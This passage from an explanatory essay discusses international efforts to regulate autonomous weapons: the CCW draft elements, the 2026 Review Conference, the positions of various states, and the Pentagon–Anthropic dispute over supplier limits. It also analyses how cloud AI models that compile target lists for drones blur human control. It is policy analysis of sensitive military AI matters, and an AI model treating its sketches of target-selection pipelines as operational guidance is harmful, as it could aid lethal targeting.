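- limits apply to the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks;
- the system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention;
- people can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can destroy or disable itself;
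- the weapon operates inside a defined perimeter and only against military objects.

Oksana's order for a strike on howitzers would nearly meet this list. She could not have recalled the drone, but it would disarm itself when its time ran out. The draft joined these two safeguards with "and/or", so either one would be enough. The ICRC would ask for more, because it wants users to be able to intervene and switch the weapon off.

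The draft's firmest provisions largely repeated existing law. It prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. It used "should" for the listed control measures, for testing weapons in realistic simulations and for training the people who use them. Under the draft, states should also take measures to prevent and reduce automation bias "as much as possible". A government could claim to have done this with an hour-long lecture, although the experiments give little reason to think a lecture would work. A requirement to measure what share of wrong alerts reviewers stop would be harder to evade.

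The group changed this text before adopting it. The December draft did not yet contain paragraph 25's exclusion for targets that people have determined. At the preparatory meeting, Austria complained that the group had deleted important paragraphs and that a few states had proposed changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute. The December list therefore shows what governments were discussing, not what they finally accepted.

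The elements concern weapons that can attack without human intervention. A provision on automation bias is odd there, because that bias is the typical failing of people who approve a machine's recommendations. The provision is still of some use, for example when a supervisor has a veto or a commander trusts a detector too much when planning. But it does not cover Lesia unless her drones could also attack without her. To protect people from reflexive approvals, governments would have to extend the provision to recommendations or write a separate one.

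### Two more years of talks

The elements went to the Review Conference of the CCW, which met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until the early hours of 21 November. The conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal form it should take, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying that the path to a binding instrument was still open. The UN secretary-general had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026.

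Most governments wanted to go further. In a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 states had supported a call to negotiate an instrument. By August, more than 70 had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. But the CCW works by consensus, so a few states can block an agreement. The Swiss broadcaster RTS reported that the United States and Russia opposed binding rules. When some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", the conference chose a weaker verb (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*).

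Russia's delegate said in September that his government believes international humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that nobody has made a convincing case for further restrictions in advance. He said that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm, and that human control was important but each state should decide on its form. In a 2018 paper cited by the Congressional Research Service, the United States likewise argued that automated functions can make strikes more accurate and endanger fewer civilians. It has promoted a non-binding declaration on military AI, which 58 states had endorsed by November 2024.

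Austria wants a treaty because it fears that many different national interpretations would undermine the law. It also doubts that more discussion without a clear aim would settle what ten years of talks have not. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, urged states to give themselves one year to negotiate, before autonomous weapons become entrenched in military practice. The ICRC regretted the outcome of the conference. It wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, with limits on the rest.

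The argument that autonomous weapons are more accurate is a fair reply to a total ban, but most supporters of a treaty are not asking for a total ban. If the weapons are more accurate, they should have little trouble passing the tests that a treaty might demand. Russia wants each state to choose its own form of control, which is harder to accept because any state could then declare a 15-second veto sufficient and no other government would have grounds to object.

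Supporters of a treaty could leave the CCW and negotiate elsewhere without Russia or the United States, as most states did with anti-personnel mines, but the treaty would not bind two of the countries whose drones worry them most. Even the states that joined would struggle to check on one another, because an inspector cannot tell from a drone's hardware what its software can do. The treaty would therefore depend heavily on each state's own tests and records.

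### Limits set by companies

Companies can also try to restrict how armies use their models. According to Just Security, the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic clashed in February 2026 over issues including the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court. In October, The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* reported that Anthropic had asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear the case, a request companies usually make after losing before a smaller panel of judges.

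The White House has since made such limits harder to impose. Its June memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which troops depend, or materially change one without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that many see the rule on contracts as a response to the Anthropic dispute.

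The government has a strong argument against a supplier's off switch, because soldiers can die if a tool stops in the middle of a mission. Elected leaders and commanders also answer for a war in a way that a company doesn't. But a supplier may know about a weakness that nobody at the front knows about, as the engineers who found the problem with vans did. A contract could require the company to report such weaknesses to the units that use its model, without giving it the power to switch the model off.

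A company's refusal to supply fully autonomous weapons would not by itself stop a customer from using its model to recommend targets for a human to approve. It would also not affect most of today's strike drones, since much of the visual AI on Ukrainian drones builds on small, free programs such as YOLOv8 that anyone can download.

A supplier could instead set a technical limit by offering its model only through the cloud, so that no copy runs on a drone. The model then could not pick a target during the final approach if the drone had lost its link. The supplier could also correct a mistake for all users at once.

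Suppose, though, that a cloud model reads intelligence reports and drone footage and compiles a list of 40 vehicles, each with a picture and a location. Someone loads the list onto 40 drones. Each drone flies out, loses its link and uses a small onboard program to find the vehicle in its picture. The cloud model has chosen the targets even though it runs only in the data centre.

How much human judgement remains depends on what happened to the list before launch. If analysts examined every vehicle and rejected the doubtful ones, people selected the targets. If an officer approved all 40 in a minute, the approval involved as little judgement as Lesia's. If the list described kinds of vehicle, such as "pickup with a roof aerial", the onboard program selected the particular pickup. The large model is in the same place in all three cases, so its location doesn't determine how much human judgement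 remains.

Splitting the work also makes mistakes harder to see. If 5 per cent of the entries are wrong, and the onboard programs attack the wrong vehicle in 5 per cent of the remaining cases, about four of the 40 strikes will go wrong, but the supplier of the cloud model would expect two if it tested only its own product.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain of software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system. Reviewers would then have to test the list and the drones together. Without a limit, the definition might cover every map and database that an army uses. The most natural limit is to include only software whose output names or ranks things to attack. That would cover the cloud model, Avengers and the detector on an unarmed reconnaissance drone, even when a human approves each strike.
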